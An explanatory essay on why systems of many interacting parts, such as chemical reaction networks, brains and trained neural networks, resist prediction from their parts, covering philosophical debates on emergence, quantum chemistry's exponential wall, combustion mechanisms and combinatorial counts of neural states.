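# Why systems of many interacting parts are harder to predict from their parts than simple reactions: chemical networks, brains and artificial neural networks

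## What is meant by saying that a whole cannot be predicted from its parts?

A gas consists of molecules, a living cell of proteins and smaller molecules, a brain of nerve cells, and an artificial neural network of simple numerical units. Researchers often know very well how one part behaves. Philosophers of science have long asked whether that knowledge is enough to predict what the whole will do, and the question also has practical importance in chemistry, biology and computing. The answer varies a great deal from system to system.

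Hydrogen gas and iodine vapour react in a hot flask to form hydrogen iodide, at a rate proportional to the product of their concentrations, while some of the hydrogen iodide breaks up again. A chemist who has measured the rate constants at that temperature can calculate by hand how much of each gas the flask will hold after an hour. A living cell runs on similar reactions: one protein sticks to another, an enzyme splits a sugar, a molecule comes loose from its binding site. But a biologist cannot tell from a list of these reactions, however long, whether a particular cell will divide tonight.

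A trained neural network, the kind of program behind chatbots and image classifiers, has even simpler parts. Each unit, or artificial neuron, multiplies the numbers it receives by fixed weights, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple function, a calculation that can be done by hand. The engineers who trained the network have every weight on file, but they still have to run it to find out how it will answer a new question. The parts of all three systems follow simple rules, but only the flask's behavior is easy to predict from those rules.

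### Terms

A *part*, or component, is a unit of a system whose behaviour follows a known rule. An iodine molecule, for example, is a part of the gas in the flask. A *local rule* determines what a part does next from its own condition and that of the few parts it touches. For example, a nerve cell fires when signals from its neighbours push its voltage past a threshold. A *state* is the condition of every part at one moment, such as "up, down, up" for a row of three light switches. The *state space* is the set of all the states a system could be in, which for the three switches contains eight states.

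Two parts *interact* when the behaviour of one depends on the other, so their joint effect is not simply the sum of their separate effects. For example, haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, has four binding sites, and oxygen bound to one makes it easier for oxygen to bind to the others.

*Coarse-graining* means replacing a detailed description of a system with one that has fewer variables but still follows a rule of its own. For example, we can describe the air in a tyre by its pressure, volume and temperature, which are related by a simple law, without tracking the position of every molecule. Quantities like these, which describe the whole without specifying the state of each part, are called *macrovariables*.

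*Predicting* a system means stating correctly what it will do, as a harbour master can do for the tides with a printed table. *Understanding* it means having an explanation of why it behaves as it does. The explanation must be shorter than a full description of the system and must also cover changed conditions. For example, someone who knows how the Moon's gravity raises the tides can also say what would happen if the Moon were nearer.

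Whether a system is unpredictable depends on what one is trying to predict. The chemist with the flask can predict the concentrations, which are macrovariables, but not where any single molecule will be in an hour.

### The argument from chemistry

Philosophers long favoured chemistry as evidence that some wholes cannot be deduced from their parts. In *Of the Composition of Causes*, a chapter of his *System of Logic* (1843), the English philosopher John Stuart Mill contrasted chemistry with mechanics. If one force drives a body north and another drives it east, the body ends up where it would have arrived had the forces acted one after the other. Anyone who knows the separate effects can therefore calculate the joint effect, even for a combination nobody has tried. Mill argued that this method fails for chemical combination. Water shows no trace of the properties of hydrogen or oxygen, and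 a chemist who wants to know what a new combination will yield has to make it to find out.

Mill added the qualification "at least in the present state of our knowledge", and he thought further laws might one day connect the qualities of a compound with those of its elements and so make chemistry deductive. Some properties, such as weight, do add up in compounds, and Dalton's law of definite proportions already gave the quantities in which elements combine. He was firmer about living things, holding that the separate actions of the ingredients would never add up to the action of a living body.

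The British philosopher C. D. Broad argued in *Mechanism and Its Alternatives* (1925) that explaining a whole from its parts always requires two independent pieces of information: how the parts behave separately, and the law by which their separate behaviours combine. For example, knowing how fast each of two taps fills a tank when running alone does not logically imply that both together will deliver the sum, since taps on the same pipe may each run more slowly when both are open. People overlook the need for a combining law in machines because experience has supplied it so often. Someone who has never seen a clock can predict how one will behave from its construction and the general laws of mechanics. Chemists had no such general law for silver chloride. Even if they studied silver, chlorine and every other compound of either, they would still need a sample of silver chloride to learn its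 properties.

Broad distinguished this kind of unpredictability from mere difficulty. He imagined a "mathematical archangel" who could do any calculation and see the structure of atoms as easily as people see haystacks. The archangel could deduce the behaviour of silver chloride without ever having observed it if chemistry is fundamentally mechanical, but not if compounds are *emergent* in Broad's sense. Broad did not claim to know which was the case.

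Within a few years quantum mechanics had supplied the general law that Broad lacked. Schrödinger's equation covers the electrons and nuclei of any compound, and physicists used it to explain why atoms bond. In 1929 Paul Dirac declared that the laws behind all of chemistry were completely known and only the equations were too complicated to solve (quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reduction and Emergence in Chemistry*). The philosopher Brian McLaughlin argued in 1992 that this success brought down the school of thought that ran from Mill to Broad. In *The Rise and Fall of a Myth about British Emergentism*, Hilbert and Sartenaer argue that the damage came instead from philosophical critics, who attacked the idea of emergence as incoherent and the belief in it as groundless. One of those criticisms applies directly to Broad's example. It holds that people learned the laws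 of motion from experience too, so the clock differed from the silver chloride only because someone had found the general law for the clock and not yet for the compound. Hilbert and Sartenaer disagree with McLaughlin about why philosophers lost interest in emergence, but they do not contest his conclusion that compounds are not emergent, though they say that one could.

There is still a gap in the deduction of chemistry from physics. Acetone and propionaldehyde, which Broad mentions, contain the same atoms in the same numbers but behave very differently. Scerri (2024), in *A Commentary on Robin Hendry’s Views on Molecular Structure*, points out that compounds related in this way have identical Hamiltonians. The Hamiltonian is the expression for the total energy that goes into Schrödinger's equation, so the equation in its strict form does not single out either structure. In practice, chemists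 use an approximation in which they assume an arrangement of the nuclei and calculate what the electrons do around it. Philosophers disagree about whether the gap reflects something deep about molecules or results from the idealised picture of a single molecule alone in space. Either way, it does little to support the original argument, which required that chemical properties follow from no general law. For most purposes, the difficulty that remained after quantum mechanics was the one Dirac named, that we know the laws but cannot work out their consequences.

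### Reduction and construction

That trouble is easy to miss because two different claims are often called reductionism. One is that everything, including living bodies and brains, obeys the same basic laws. The other is that a scientist can start from those laws and work out the rest. In *More Is Different*, the physicist Philip W. Anderson (1972) called these the reductionist and constructionist hypotheses. He fully accepted the first but denied that the second follows from it. As a point of logic he is plainly right, since matter could obey laws from which nobody can calculate its behavior. His examples are meant to show that the distinction matters in practice.

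Anderson begins with the ammonia molecule. Chemists draw it as a pyramid, with a negatively charged nitrogen atom at the tip and three positively charged hydrogens at the base. This uneven charge gives the pyramid an electric dipole moment, which quantum mechanics rules out for any stationary state, meaning a state that does not change with time. The pyramid is not a stationary state, because the nitrogen leaks through the triangle of hydrogens and turns the pyramid inside out, about thirty billion times a second by Anderson's figure. The stationary state is an equal mixture of the pyramid and its inverse, and it has no dipole moment. A larger molecule such as sugar, with some forty atoms, does not turn itself inside out at ordinary temperatures, and all the sugar molecules that living organisms make spiral in the same direction. The sugar molecule therefore lacks the left-right symmetry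 of the laws that govern it, which physicists call *broken symmetry*.

Anderson then challenges his readers to predict the inversion of ammonia from the laws of quantum mechanics without using the pyramid, a shape that no stationary state has. Physicists can calculate the inversion, but the description that makes the calculation manageable came from familiarity with ammonia rather than from the laws. Prediction from the laws is harder still for larger bodies, because properties such as the rigidity of a crystal become exact only in the limit of infinitely many particles. Someone with the basic laws and a computer would have to solve a problem about infinitely many bodies and then apply the answer to a finite one.

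Superconductivity, the loss of all electrical resistance in some cold metals, is his most telling case. Physicists had every law they needed to explain it thirty years before anyone did. Because they did eventually explain it, the case counts against easy construction but not against reduction. A faster computer might not have shortened the wait, because physicists lacked the right idea of what the electrons were doing together.

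Anderson concluded from such cases that each science, from particle physics up to psychology and the social sciences, needs "entirely new laws, concepts, and generalizations". Others dispute the word "laws". In 1995 the particle physicist Steven Weinberg published a defence of reductionism in The New York Review of Books. He accepted that it can be useful to think about cold fronts when forecasting the weather, and that prisons, people and thunderstorms are too complicated for anyone to predict by following their elementary particles. He was defending reductionism as a view of nature, not as a prescription for research. On this view, tracing each scientific principle back to the principles that explain it leads towards a common source, and no law of weather or psychology is independent of physics. Explanations must add historical accidents, such as the size of the Earth's orbit, to the laws,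 but they don't need anything like a life force.

In that essay Weinberg was answering other critics. He did not mention Anderson or claim that the behaviour of a whole can be constructed from the basic laws. Anderson replied later in *Facing Up* (2002), a review of Weinberg's book of that title. He professed to agree with 99 per cent of Weinberg's opinions, but in the remaining one per cent he held that the structure of science is "more web than tree". Adaptive evolution, irreversibility and broken symmetry are generalisations that connect many sciences and do not depend on the detailed nature of the underlying particles. Morrison (2006), in *Emergence, Reduction, and Theoretical Principles*, lends this some support with the example of superconductors. Their infinite conductivity follows from a broken symmetry, and physicists could replace their present account of how the symmetry breaks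 without changing that prediction. Weinberg could reply that a principle may not depend on lower-level details and still be explained at that lower level. The two disagree about which laws should be called fundamental and, in the years when both testified before Congress about a very expensive particle accelerator, they also disagreed about what should be funded. They agree that the basic laws do not let anyone compute a thunderstorm particle by particle.

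### Four obstacles

People who accept reduction may still call a system unpredictable because of any of four difficulties. None would stop Broad's archangel from predicting the system if he also had exact measurements, so none is emergence in Broad's sense. They do stop human beings, and they need different remedies.

Sometimes a whole cannot be predicted because we don't know enough about its parts or their settings. Broad noted that nobody perceives the structure of an atom directly, so scientists have to infer it from how matter behaves in bulk. Similarly, a biologist modelling a cell often has to infer how fast its reactions run and how many copies of each protein it contains. More measurement helps with this problem, which an engineer with a file of a neural network's weights does not have.

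Sensitivity to small errors is a separate problem, which remains even after every part has been found and measured, because no measurement is perfect. Suppose the error in a forecast doubles every day. An initial error of one part in a million then grows as large as the quantity being forecast in about twenty days, and instruments a thousand times more precise extend the forecast by only about ten days. Weinberg remarked, in the New York Review of Books essay, that systems which classical physics describes well can be so sensitive to their starting conditions that they are unpredictable in practice, even though their laws are deterministic.

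A whole may also be hard to predict because its parts can be arranged in too many ways. Schrödinger's equation is a severe case, because its solution must assign a number to every joint arrangement of the particles. On a crude grid of ten points in each direction, one particle has 1,000 possible positions, two have a million joint positions, and ten have 10³⁰. Morrison, following the physicists Robert Laughlin and David Pines, puts the limit of accurate solution at around ten particles and attributes it to this growth rather than to a lack of computing power. Approximate methods reach much larger systems, but on her account they use experimental results, so the chemist is predicting the whole partly from observations of it.

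The last obstacle is the lack of a shortcut, which can arise even for someone who knows every part exactly and asks about a single starting state. An astronomer can use a formula for a planet's orbit to find where it will be in a hundred years, without working out its position on each day before then. Some processes appear to have no such shortcut, and the only way to learn the result of the millionth step is to carry out the 999,999 before it. This property is called *computational irreducibility*, and many philosophers now use "weak" emergence to mean something like it. A trained network can present both this problem and the problem of combinations. Running the network on one question may take seconds, but an engineer cannot try every question that users might ask. Unless somebody finds a description of the network shorter than its list of weights, trying them all is the only general way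 to find out how it will respond to every question.

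## What makes a simple reaction predictable?

In the reaction A + B ⇌ C, a molecule of A joins a molecule of B to make one of C, and C can split back into A and B. Chemists predict the reaction's course with the *law of mass action*. Under this law, the rate of an elementary step (a single event in which molecules collide or one molecule breaks up) is proportional to the concentration of each molecule taking part. Doubling the amount of A in a flask doubles how often an A meets a B, and doubling both A and B quadruples it.

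Let *a*, *b* and *c* stand for the three concentrations, *k*₁ for the rate constant of joining and *k*₂ for that of breaking up. The concentration of C then changes at the rate

d*c*/d*t* = *k*₁*ab* − *k*₂*c*

This has three unknowns, but matter is conserved, and every C that forms uses up one A and one B. If the flask starts with 1 unit each of A and B and no C, then *a* and *b* always equal 1 − *c*, and only *c* is left to find.

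At equilibrium C forms as fast as it breaks up, so *k*₁(1 − *c*)² = *k*₂*c*. The value of *c* therefore depends only on the ratio *k*₁/*k*₂, which chemists call the *equilibrium constant*. If this constant is 2, the equation becomes 2(1 − *c*)² = *c*, or 2*c*² − 5*c* + 2 = 0, which has the solutions *c* = 0.5 and *c* = 2. The solution *c* = 2 would leave a negative amount of A, so *c* = 0.5 and half of the starting material ends up as C.

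The rate equation also has an exact solution for every moment before equilibrium. With *k*₁ = 2 and *k*₂ = 1 per minute, it is *c* = 2(*E* − 1)/(4*E* − 1), where *E* = e³ᵗ and *t* is the time in minutes. This gives 0.41 after half a minute and 0.48 after a minute, without calculating the amounts in between. The equation also predicts that starting with 2 units of A instead of 1 raises the final amount of C from 0.5 to about 0.72. The effect of the extra A depends on how much B there is, so A and B interact, but mass action is a combining law of the kind Broad asked for. Small errors in the measurements change the prediction only slightly. If the chemist's value for the equilibrium constant is 10 per cent too high, the predicted *c* is 0.52 instead of 0.50.

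The reaction is predictable partly because the flask holds only three *chemical species*, or distinct kinds of molecule. All molecules of A are identical, so the chemist can count them without tracking each one, and a single constant describes each step. The large number of molecules also helps. Individual collisions happen by chance, but among 10²⁰ molecules the random variation in the count is only around 10¹⁰, or one part in ten billion. With ten molecules, the same equation would give at best a rough average.

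### Where the constants come from

The law of mass action does not determine the values of *k*₁ and *k*₂. Wen, Spotte-Smith and colleagues explain in *Chemical reaction networks and opportunities for machine learning* that chemists take such numbers from experiments, earlier literature, models fitted to similar reactions or quantum-mechanical calculation. A chemist who measures the constants in a flask of A and B is predicting the reaction partly from observations of that reaction. To predict it from its parts alone, she would have to calculate the constants from the electrons and nuclei.

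Dirac called this calculation too complicated in 1929. The physicist Walter Kohn (1999), in his *Nobel Lecture*, passed on an oral tradition that Dirac also declared that chemistry had come to an end.

The calculation is manageable for the smallest molecules, such as hydrogen, H₂, which has two electrons. To find its energy, physicists guess a formula with adjustable numbers for the *wavefunction*, the mathematical object that Schrödinger's equation determines. No guess can give an energy below the true minimum, so they adjust the numbers until the energy is as low as possible. Kohn compares the early results with experiment. The binding energy, in electronvolts (eV), is the energy needed to pull the two atoms apart, and the distance between the nuclei is in ångströms (Å), or ten-billionths of a metre.

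| Source of the value | Binding energy (eV) | Distance (Å) |
|---|---|---|
| Heitler and London, 1927 | 3.14 | 0.87 |
| Mulliken, 1928 | 2.65 | 0.76 |
| Hartree–Fock method | 3.63 | 0.74 |
| James and Coolidge, 1933 | 4.70 | 0.740 |
| Experiment | 4.75 | 0.740 |

Chemists typically need the energy to within 0.1 eV and the distance to within 0.01 Å. James and Coolidge achieved both with at most 13 adjustable numbers, and the estimated errors of later calculations of the same kind are smaller than those of the measurements. For H₂, at least, chemists can calculate the compound's properties from the laws without observing it.

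### The exponential wall

The method breaks down as electrons are added, because the number of their joint arrangements grows so fast. With ten grid points for each of an electron's three coordinates, a table of the wavefunction of *N* electrons needs 10³ᴺ entries. In practice, people tune a formula instead of writing out a table, but the number of adjustable numbers in the formula also grows exponentially. Kohn estimated that a satisfactory formula needs 3 to 10 of them per coordinate, which makes between 3³ᴺ and 10³ᴺ in total. At the lower figure, a computer that could handle a billion adjustable numbers could treat six electrons. Clever methods might raise this to about twenty, but a hundred electrons would need something like 10¹⁵⁰ adjustable numbers. Kohn called this growth an "exponential wall".

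He went further and argued that beyond about a thousand electrons the wavefunction is not a legitimate scientific concept, since nobody could calculate it or write it down accurately. Suppose a physicist calculates the wavefunction of a ten-electron molecule so well that its overlap with the true one is 0.99, where 1 is a perfect match. For a hundred copies of the molecule, even if they do not interact, the overlap is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 0.37. For a thousand copies it is about 0.00004.

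Kohn pointed out that some wavefunctions that fail this test badly still give accurate energies, because an energy depends on far fewer variables than the full wavefunction does. A chemist who wants only the energy can therefore do without most of the full description. The difficulty is finding a smaller description that keeps the information needed to calculate the energy.

*Density functional theory*, which Kohn developed with Pierre Hohenberg and Lu Sham in the 1960s, uses the electron density, the amount of electron charge at each point in space. The density depends on only three coordinates, however many electrons there are, so a table of it on the same crude grid needs 1,000 entries for ten electrons or a hundred.

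Hohenberg and Kohn proved that, surprisingly, so small a table is enough, at least in principle, for the lowest-energy state. Suppose that two different sets of nuclei gave rise to the same electron density. Each set has its own lowest-energy wavefunction, and using either wavefunction with the other set of nuclei must give an energy above that set's minimum. This gives two inequalities. Because the densities are the same, adding the inequalities cancels everything except the two minimum energies, leaving the contradiction that their sum is less than itself. Two different sets of nuclei therefore cannot share a density, so the density determines the nuclei. The nuclei determine Schrödinger's equation, and the equation determines everything else about the molecule.

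The proof does not supply a usable formula for calculating the energy from the density, and the exact definition still requires a search through wavefunctions of all the electrons. Kohn and Sham avoided most of this problem by replacing the real electrons with imaginary ones that don't interact but have the same density. The remaining term, the exchange-correlation energy, contains what the replacement misses about how real electrons stay apart. An exact formula for this term exists in principle, but nobody knows it, as Physics Today's *A half century of density functional theory* explains, so practical work needs an approximation.

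The first approximation treats each point as if it lay in a uniform gas of electrons with the local density. Kohn reported that this typically gives bond lengths to within about 1 per cent, but the energies needed to break molecules apart only to within 10 or 20 per cent, and that it can fail altogether in materials where the electrons interact very strongly. Better approximations followed. By 1999 the method could handle hundreds or even thousands of atoms, where wavefunction methods managed about ten. Chemists give up the guarantee that comes with an exact equation, and rely instead on approximations that physicists have brought in from outside the theory and that experience has shown to work. They also give up some detail, though an accurate wavefunction can have up to a billion terms, too many for anyone to take in. Hoffmann and Malrieu discuss this tension between calculating and understanding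 at length in *Simulation vs. Understanding*.

Rate constants are harder to calculate accurately than bond lengths. Most reactions have an energy barrier that the atoms must cross as they rearrange, and the rate depends exponentially on its height. An error of 0.1 eV in the barrier changes the calculated rate about fiftyfold at room temperature and about threefold at 1,000 kelvin. The usual test case is H + H₂, in which a hydrogen atom bonds with one atom of the molecule and frees the other. The system has only three electrons, few enough for very accurate calculations, though these must cover many positions of the three nuclei as they approach and separate. Calculated and measured rates agree closely. For larger reactions, chemists usually combine calculation with measurement.

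### Burning hydrogen

Schoolbooks write the burning of hydrogen as 2H₂ + O₂ → 2H₂O. It looks no harder than A + B ⇌ C, but mass action does not apply to it, because it is not an elementary step. Two hydrogen molecules and an oxygen molecule do not collide and come apart as water. The line is a summary of many steps, most of which involve short-lived fragments that do not appear in it. Three of the important ones are

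H + O₂ → OH + O
O + H₂ → OH + H
OH + H₂ → H₂O + H

Starting from one free hydrogen atom, the first two steps leave two OH fragments and one hydrogen atom. Each OH then reacts with a hydrogen molecule and releases another hydrogen atom, making three in total. Each of these can start the sequence again, so the number of free hydrogen atoms can multiply until the mixture explodes, which the summary equation gives no reason to expect.

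Each step has its own rate constant, which changes with temperature. *Some Important Chemical Mechanisms*, a textbook chapter, lists three numbers for each step that engineers use to calculate the constant at any temperature. The numbers for O + H₂ imply that the reaction is about thirty times faster at 2,000 kelvin than at 1,000 kelvin at the same concentrations.

A list of elementary steps with their constants is called a *mechanism*. Mechanisms for different fuels vary greatly in size. Caltech's Explosion Dynamics Laboratory keeps a collection, *Chemical Reaction and Thermodynamic Data*, that includes two for hydrogen, the widely used GRI-Mech 3.0 for natural gas (mostly methane), and one for hexane. Real petrol contains hundreds of compounds, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (LLNL) in California, so engineers use a stand-in made of a few. *Reduced chemistry for a gasoline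 surrogate valid at engine-relevant conditions* (Niemeyer and Sung, 2014) uses LLNL's mechanism for a blend of four. Convergent Science's *C3 releases updated chemical kinetic mechanism with emphasis on alternative fuel chemistry* (2026) describes a larger mechanism for many fuels and their mixtures.

| Fuel | Species | Reactions |
|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen (2011 mechanism) | 10 | 31 |
| Hydrogen (2012 mechanism) | 13 | 27 |
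| Natural gas (GRI-Mech 3.0) | 53 | 325 |
| Hexane | 449 | 2,860 |
| Petrol substitute of four compounds | 1,388 | 5,933 |
| Many fuels and blends (C3MechV4.0.1) | 4,983 | 21,653 |

The two hydrogen mechanisms differ because chemists have to decide what to include. Wen and colleagues warn that nearly every published reaction network is incomplete. A missing reaction may shift the predicted concentrations slightly or make the predicted products wrong. Searching for reactions by quantum calculation alone takes too much computation for molecules with more than about ten atoms heavier than hydrogen. Isooctane, a main ingredient of the petrol substitute, has eight such atoms before any oxygen attaches to it.

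The constants are uncertain too, and engineers narrow them down partly by using measurements of flames. In *Optimized Kinetics Mechanism and Calculator for Natural Gas Combustion*, Smith, Golden and colleagues describe building GRI-Mech 3.0 from published values for the separate steps, then adjusting the most influential constants, within their margins of error, until the whole mechanism best fitted measured flame speeds, ignition delays and concentrations. So GRI-Mech does not predict flames purely from separately measured steps. The larger C3 mechanism also contains tuned parts. Pratali Maffei and Faravelli (2025) report this in *Modeling combustion chemistry using C3MechV4.0* and test the mechanism against a wide range of measurements, some of them new. In Convergent Science's announcement, the project's technical director says that accurate rate constants keep the mechanism predictive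 in conditions nobody has studied. That may well be right for conditions close to the tested ones, but a good fit to known flames cannot establish it for very different conditions.

Once engineers have a mechanism, they apply mass action to every step. There is usually no simple formula for the concentrations, as there is for A + B ⇌ C, so a computer calculates them all together. The computing time can grow with the cube of the number of species. A detailed engine simulation divides the chamber into 10,000 to 10 million cells and repeats the calculation in each, so a mechanism with 1,388 species would take far too long to simulate.

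Niemeyer and Sung therefore simplified the petrol mechanism by removing species that had little influence on the fuel and oxygen, merging molecules with the same atoms in different arrangements if their amounts rose and fell together, and replacing the rate equations of some very short-lived species with simpler algebra. Because a species' influence depends on which others remain, one stage of their method recalculated the error after every removal. To keep the error in ignition delay within about 10 per cent of the full mechanism, they needed 79 species for hot conditions like those in ordinary engines and 148 for cooler conditions. Since computation grows with the cube of the number of species, the chemistry in the 79-species version takes about 5,000 times less computation than in the full mechanism.

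The reduction holds only for that blend and those ranges of temperature and pressure. Niemeyer and Sung had earlier found that reducing each ingredient's mechanism separately and combining the results can miss important interactions between the ingredients. They started with a complete list of species, which biologists lack for many protein signalling networks because a few binding rules can generate more species than anyone could write out.

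## How fast do the possible states multiply when parts are added?

Adding a light switch to a row doubles the number of possible states, because each state of the old row can occur with the new switch on or off. A row of *n* switches therefore has 2ⁿ states, so ten switches have 1,024 and twenty have about a million. If each part has *k* possible conditions, every new part multiplies the total by *k*, and *n* parts have *k*ⁿ states. Ten dice can land in 6¹⁰ ways, or about 60 million. Kohn's exponential wall comes from the same formula, with electrons as the parts and their possible positions as the conditions.

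The number of pairs grows much more slowly. Each of *n* parts has *n* − 1 possible partners, and adding these up counts each pair twice, so there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. Ten parts form 45 pairs and a hundred form 4,950. If groups can be any size, there are 2ⁿ of them, the same as the number of on/off states, because each part is either in or out of a group. This count includes the empty group and the groups of one.

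### What interaction costs

A system with many possible states can still be easy to describe. A hundred tossed coins have about 10³⁰ states, but if the coins don't affect each other, a hundred numbers giving each coin's chance of heads describe them completely. The probability of any particular state is the product of the probabilities of each coin's result.

The firing rates of individual nerve cells don't determine how often the cells fire together. Suppose an experimenter divides a recording into short slices of time and calls a cell "on" in a slice if it fires. If two cells are each on in 10 per cent of the slices and are independent, both will be on in 1 per cent. But with the same individual rates, both could be on in 5 per cent, so the experimenter needs a third number for how often they are on together. For *n* cells, one number for each cell and one for each pair makes a total of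 *n*(*n* + 1)/2.

Even that may be too few. Three parts could each be on half the time, with any two of them on together a quarter of the time, and three fair coins would give the same figures. But if the number of parts that are on is always even, four of the eight states never occur. One of these is the state with all three on, which would happen with the coins one time in eight. Someone who studied the parts only singly and in pairs could not tell this system from the coins. A full description needs a seventh number, for the group of three.

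If any group of parts may matter, the description needs one number for every group except the empty one, or 2ⁿ − 1 numbers. Counting the probabilities of the states gives the same total. There are 2ⁿ of them, but they must add up to one, so the last follows from the rest.

| On/off parts | Numbers needed if parts are independent | If only single parts and pairs matter | If any group may matter |
|---|---|---|---|
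| 10 | 10 | 55 | 1,023 |
| 40 | 40 | 820 | 1.1 × 10¹² |
| 100 | 100 | 5,050 | 1.3 × 10³⁰ |
| 200 | 200 | 20,100 | 1.6 × 10⁶⁰ |

The column for pairs assumes that the system has no structure beyond what the measurements of single parts and pairs require. Infinitely many lists of probabilities can agree with those measurements, but *Searching for simplicity* (2010) points out that exactly one of them adds no further structure. Physicists call it the *maximum entropy* distribution, and this is the one that 55 or 820 numbers determine.

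A system with an enormous number of possible states can still have a short set of local rules. In a system of a hundred on/off parts, for example, each part's next state might depend only on its own current state and those of two neighbours. Each part then faces eight possible situations, so 800 entries determine what follows every one of the roughly 10³⁰ states. Following one starting state for one step takes a hundred look-ups. The number of states becomes a problem when a question concerns all of them, such as how often each occurs or whether any leads to a breakdown.

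### What a recording can contain

Neuroscientists ran into this problem when they began recording many cells at once. *Statistical mechanics for networks of real neurons* (Meshulam and Bialek, 2024) describes early experiments on the salamander retina, the sheet of nerve cells at the back of the eye. The experimenters showed the retina films of natural scenes, recorded up to forty cells for up to an hour, and divided the recording into slices of 20 milliseconds. An hour contains 180,000 slices, whereas forty cells have 1.1 trillion possible states. Even if no state repeated, the recording could include only about one in six million of them.

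Recording for longer hardly helps, because doubling the time makes up for only one additional cell. *Information Entropy Production of Spatio-Temporal Maximum Entropy Distributions* (2015) notes that two hours of recording produce fewer than 2¹⁹ patterns, while a hundred cells have 2¹⁰⁰ possible ones. Thirty-eight cells have more possible states than there are time slices in a century, and 65 have more than there have been since the Big Bang. In *Clustering of Neural Activity*, Berry and Tkačik (2020) estimate that 200 or more of the retina's output cells jointly encode any one spot in the visual field, which gives about 10⁶⁰ possible patterns.

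Most states of such a group will therefore never occur, let alone occur often enough for anyone to measure their probabilities. Meshulam and Bialek do not find this alarming, since the same is true of the molecules in the air. But they conclude that prediction is possible only if the probabilities follow some simpler pattern. Without one, nobody could learn anything about the other states from those seen so far.

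*Searching for collective behavior in a network of real neurons* (2013) points out that an experiment of reasonable size can still estimate averages when there are far too many states to count. Suppose each cell fires twice a second, so that it is on in 4 per cent of the slices, or 7,200 slices in an hour. In that hour, two independent cells are on together in about 290 slices, three in about 12, and four in less than one. An hour is therefore enough to measure single cells and pairs fairly well, but not most of the 91,390 possible groups of four among forty cells. Groups of cells that tend to fire together are easier to measure, because they provide more joint events to count.

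Experimenters can therefore measure as many numbers as the table's first two columns require, but not as many as the last. The first column treats cells as independent, which is too simple for the retina. Tkačik, Marre and colleagues (2014) found in *Searching for Collective Behavior in a Large Network of Sensory Neurons* that interactions in groups as small as ten cells were already too strong to treat as minor corrections to independence. Pairwise models describe groups of fewer than twenty cortical cells very well, as Olsen, Whitlock and Roudi (2024) confirmed in *The quality and complexity of pairwise maximum entropy models*, but larger groups are a harder test.

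### Koch's ten million years

In *Modular Biological Complexity*, the neuroscientist Christof Koch (2012) used a much faster-growing count to argue that a full understanding of the brain is very far off. He was responding to predictions that within a decade computers could simulate a whole human brain, and that people would then understand how it works, eliminate all diseases and upload themselves. Koch objected that living systems consist of many different kinds of parts, which interact over distances from nanometres to metres and times from microseconds to years. To understand such a system completely, he argued, scientists would have to probe a large fraction of its interactions by experiment or computation.

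The chemist Ashutosh Jogalekar explained Koch's numbers in Scientific American's *Modular complexity, and reverse engineering the brain*. They are *Bell numbers*, which count the ways to divide a set into groups so that each member belongs to exactly one group. Three proteins can be grouped in 5 ways, because they can all stay apart, all join, or form any of three pairs with one protein left over. Ten proteins can be grouped in 115,975 ways. The sending side of a typical synapse, the junction where one nerve cell signals to another, contains about a thousand proteins, and the Bell number for a thousand proteins has more than 1,900 digits.

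For a visual cortex of 2 million neurons, Koch estimated that probing the interactions would take on the order of 10 million years. He assumed that the technology would improve in line with Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. The Bell number of 2 million has more than nine million digits, so reaching it from one takes about 32 million doublings. The assumption is generous because no technology will double that often, and in effect the work would never be finished.

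But the result depends almost entirely on what one decides to count.

| What the investigator tests | 10 parts | 1,000 parts | 2 million parts | Doublings to get from one test to the number for 2 million parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every pair | 45 | 499,500 | 2 × 10¹² | 41 |
| Every group of two or more | 1,013 | about 10³⁰¹ | about 602,000 digits | 2 million |
| Every way of dividing the parts into groups | 115,975 | about 3 × 10¹⁹²⁷ | about 9.6 million digits | 32 million |

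A laboratory that could test one pair this year, and doubled its speed every two years, would test all the pairs in the visual cortex in about eighty years rather than ten million.

There is also little reason to test every grouping. "A with B, and C alone", for example, is only two smaller groups side by side. If the pair AB affects C, testing A, B and C as a group of three will show it. Testing every group of two or more parts is therefore enough, which for ten parts requires at most 1,013 tests.

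Most of those groups have no physical effect either. Science News reported an estimate of about 650,000 interactions among the proteins that some 20,000 human genes encode. If each gene made a single protein, there would be 200 million possible pairs, and only about one in 300 would interact. This fraction is rough because the estimate is old and cells make many variants of each protein. Most pairs of neurons are also unconnected. A neuron has about ten thousand synapses, so 2 million neurons have at most 20 billion connected pairs, or 1 per cent of all possible pairs. Biologists still have to find out which pairs are connected, but anatomy rules out many without a separate experiment for each.

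Koch's figure is therefore a very loose upper bound on the number of groupings anyone would have to examine. It does not limit the work of examining them, because someone must also measure the strength and timing of each real interaction. Jogalekar adds that an interaction may differ by direction and change over time. The true number of groupings for the visual cortex is surely far below the Bell number, but it cannot be calculated from the number of parts alone because it depends on which parts actually affect each other.

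Koch was right to doubt the optimists. According to Orbiter's *Unfulfilled Promises*, the neuroscientist Henry Markram promised a simulated human brain within ten years and did not produce one in that time. But this is weak evidence for the Bell-number argument, because a simulation only needs to include the interactions that exist.

### The complexity brake

Koch had recently become chief science officer of a brain institute backed by Paul Allen, the co-founder of Microsoft. In 2011 Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves had made a related argument in MIT Technology Review against Ray Kurzweil's forecast that superhuman artificial intelligence would arrive by 2045. They argued that the deeper scientists go into a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need and the more complicated their theories become, an effect they called the "complexity brake". Kling's *The Complexity Brake*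 quotes a passage in which they contrast the brain, where evolution has shaped every structure for a particular job, with a computer, which has billions of identical transistors.

This argument depends on how many kinds of parts there are, so it does not need Bell numbers. If all the parts are alike, one rule describes how any two of them interact. With ten kinds there may be 55 different rules, counting those between two parts of the same kind, and with a thousand kinds, 500,500. Allen and Greaves probably exaggerated how precisely evolution has shaped each structure. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, too few to specify a hundred trillion or so synapses one by one, so brain development must follow rules that apply to many cells at once. Even so, there are a great many kinds of cells and molecules, and learning makes the connections differ further.

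It is less clear that the brake holds back artificial intelligence. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* summarizes the argument that software of human ability would require a detailed scientific understanding of the brain, a way of duplicating brains, or something equivalent built from scratch. Cannon (2011), in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, replied that scanning lets people model and simulate systems they do not understand. This has not yet worked for a human brain, but building from scratch has gone much further. Engineers have trained artificial networks to converse and write programs without first working out how a brain does either, though they still have to explain how the networks do it.

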